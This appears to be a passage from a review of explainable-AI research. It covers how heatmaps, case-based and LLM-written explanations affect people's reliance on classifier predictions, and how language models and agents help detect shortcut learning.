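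The heatmaps' overlap with outlines of the object correlated only weakly with how well people did using them (between −0.12 and 0.22), so a heatmap that does well on this common test isn't necessarily more useful to a person. In a smaller experiment with 11 machine-learning researchers, the six who saw similar photographs got 77% right and the five who saw Grad-CAM got 68%, but these groups are too small for a firm conclusion.

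This task doesn't directly test whether people find shortcuts, because a person can reject "lorikeet" without understanding what misled the network. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis, comes closer because it includes older experiments in which 1,150 participants had to predict a classifier's decisions. One experiment used huskies and wolves, so anyone who spotted a reliance on snow could have predicted the mistakes. Uninformative explanations made participants worse at predicting the decisions than no explanation.

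### How an error comes to look reasonable

An explanation can also make people more willing to accept a mistake. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) describes a study in which 163 people saw 24 misclassified photographs, each with a similar training photograph. Half of the pairs also had boxes around the part of each picture that had influenced the classification. Participants rated how much they agreed that the label was correct, on a scale from 1 to 5.

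The network labelled a photograph of a pot pie decorated with lemons as "lemon". The boxes marked the lemon on the pie and the pulp of a lemon in the training photograph. For this and other ambiguous pictures in one of the two sets, the boxes raised the average rating from 2.83 to 3.04. Kenny and colleagues consider the increase appropriate because the picture did contain lemon. But the evidence is weak, because they singled out the ambiguous pictures after seeing the ratings and the p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-sided test.

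The boxes explain why the network predicted "lemon", but not why it scored "lemon" higher than "pot pie". If the correct label were shown with the explanation, people would be more likely to ask how the crust affected the prediction. A map of the difference between the two class scores would address that question directly. For the dogs in Nguyen's study, researchers could show photographs of both the predicted breed and the correct one. These comparisons seem promising, but neither study tested them. They would also be harder to offer to a doctor, who doesn't know the correct label and could only compare the model's most likely diagnoses.

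The same kind of explanation can also expose a fault. In another example from Kenny and colleagues, a network mistook a zebra for a fence, and the highlighted regions were blue background and grass, which few people would accept as evidence of a fence. People are probably most likely to be persuaded when the shortcut looks relevant to the task. For example, a chest drain lies in the part of an X-ray where a doctor expects to find disease, so a heatmap that highlights it may look sensible.

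People may also be persuaded without examining the explanation closely. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people treated explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging the content of each one. When the model was wrong, they did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. The paper recommends making users consider why a recommendation might be wrong before they can accept it.

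### Written explanations

Language models can explain a prediction in fluent prose, which may be easier to understand than a heatmap but also more persuasive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o predict people's income level or whether students would pass a course. They showed 320 participants the prediction either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly change participants' accuracy, but they led participants to follow GPT-4o more often, whether it was right or wrong.

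This extra reliance occurred even though participants learned the correct answer after every decision. This suggests that showing the true label may not solve the problem, but the evidence is weak because participants saw the label only after deciding and had just 20 test cases each to learn from.

People are somewhat selective about following AI advice. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) gave their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. They switched answers about half the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and about a third of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong.

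Explanations that people can check may be safer. *Show me the evidence* (2026) studied fact-checking with explanations that picked out relevant evidence and described how it supported the AI's verdict. Participants who saw these explanations didn't rely on wrong advice more than those who saw none, whereas earlier studies had found that high-level summaries could mislead people. The paper suggests that evidence makes inconsistencies easier to spot, but warns that selective evidence could be very persuasive. For an image classifier, an analyst can check "the model relied on the text in the lower left corner" by erasing the text, but an explanation like "the animal's build suggests a horse" is much harder to check.

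*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested visual explanations of biased models on 818 people, most of them with little or no knowledge of machine learning. Greater comprehension went with lower trust. This is encouraging because lower trust is the right reaction to a biased model, though a useful explanation should also leave people willing to trust a fair one.

These newer studies cover other kinds of task, so the 2022 experiment is still the most direct evidence on whether people find a shortcut that nobody has mentioned to them. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asked people to mark spurious concepts in image classifiers, but its instructions described the wolves-and-snow example and told participants to look for concepts that seemed irrelevant, which put them in much the same position as the informed group in 2022.

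### Language models as readers of explanations

A language model can also evaluate the explanations in place of a person. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) divided SHAP heatmaps into regions and gave them to GPT-4o, along with the original image, its true label and a short human description of the class. GPT-4o classified each region as relevant or irrelevant to that class. In one test, hospital tags appeared on 50% of the healthy knee X-rays in the training data but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones.

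The table shows how often the regions flagged by the language model contained part of a tag, and how much worst-group accuracy rose when the team retrained the classifier to ignore those regions.

| Language model | Correct flags | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

The accuracy gains are good evidence that the flags were useful, because they measure the classifier's behaviour and not just how sensible the verdicts sound. But the first column counts only flagged regions, so a tag the language model missed would not lower the score. The language model could also raise false alarms. It would probably flag a watermark that stands out on the heatmap even if the classifier, like some of Clark's networks, doesn't use it as a shortcut.

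The method is also best suited to objects that plainly don't belong. Koebler and colleagues say that GPT-4o could not identify which parts of a knee were relevant, so it would be unlikely to detect a shortcut in the texture of the bone. In their user study, they asked 18 people with a background in data science to mark irrelevant regions, and their answers matched GPT-4o's in 88% of cases. People can evidently find a tag or a bandage when asked to look for irrelevant regions.

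Other systems look for patterns across many examples. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extract the parts of recordings that explain a classifier's decisions, have audio-language models describe them, and use another language model to find recurring concepts. This method revealed a classifier that used laughter to predict applause. A person still has to decide whether that is a fault, since laughter and applause often occur together.

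*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) automates more of the investigation with an agent that proposes features a vision model might rely on, generates or edits images to test each one, and revises its conclusions. The tests can rule out a plausible but wrong idea, which gives the agent an advantage over someone who only looks at heatmaps. They don't help with a feature the agent never proposes, and the paper warns that the underlying language model's expectations may limit which features it considers and introduce confirmation bias. The agent did worse on models the researchers had built to depend on demographic features in unexpected ways.
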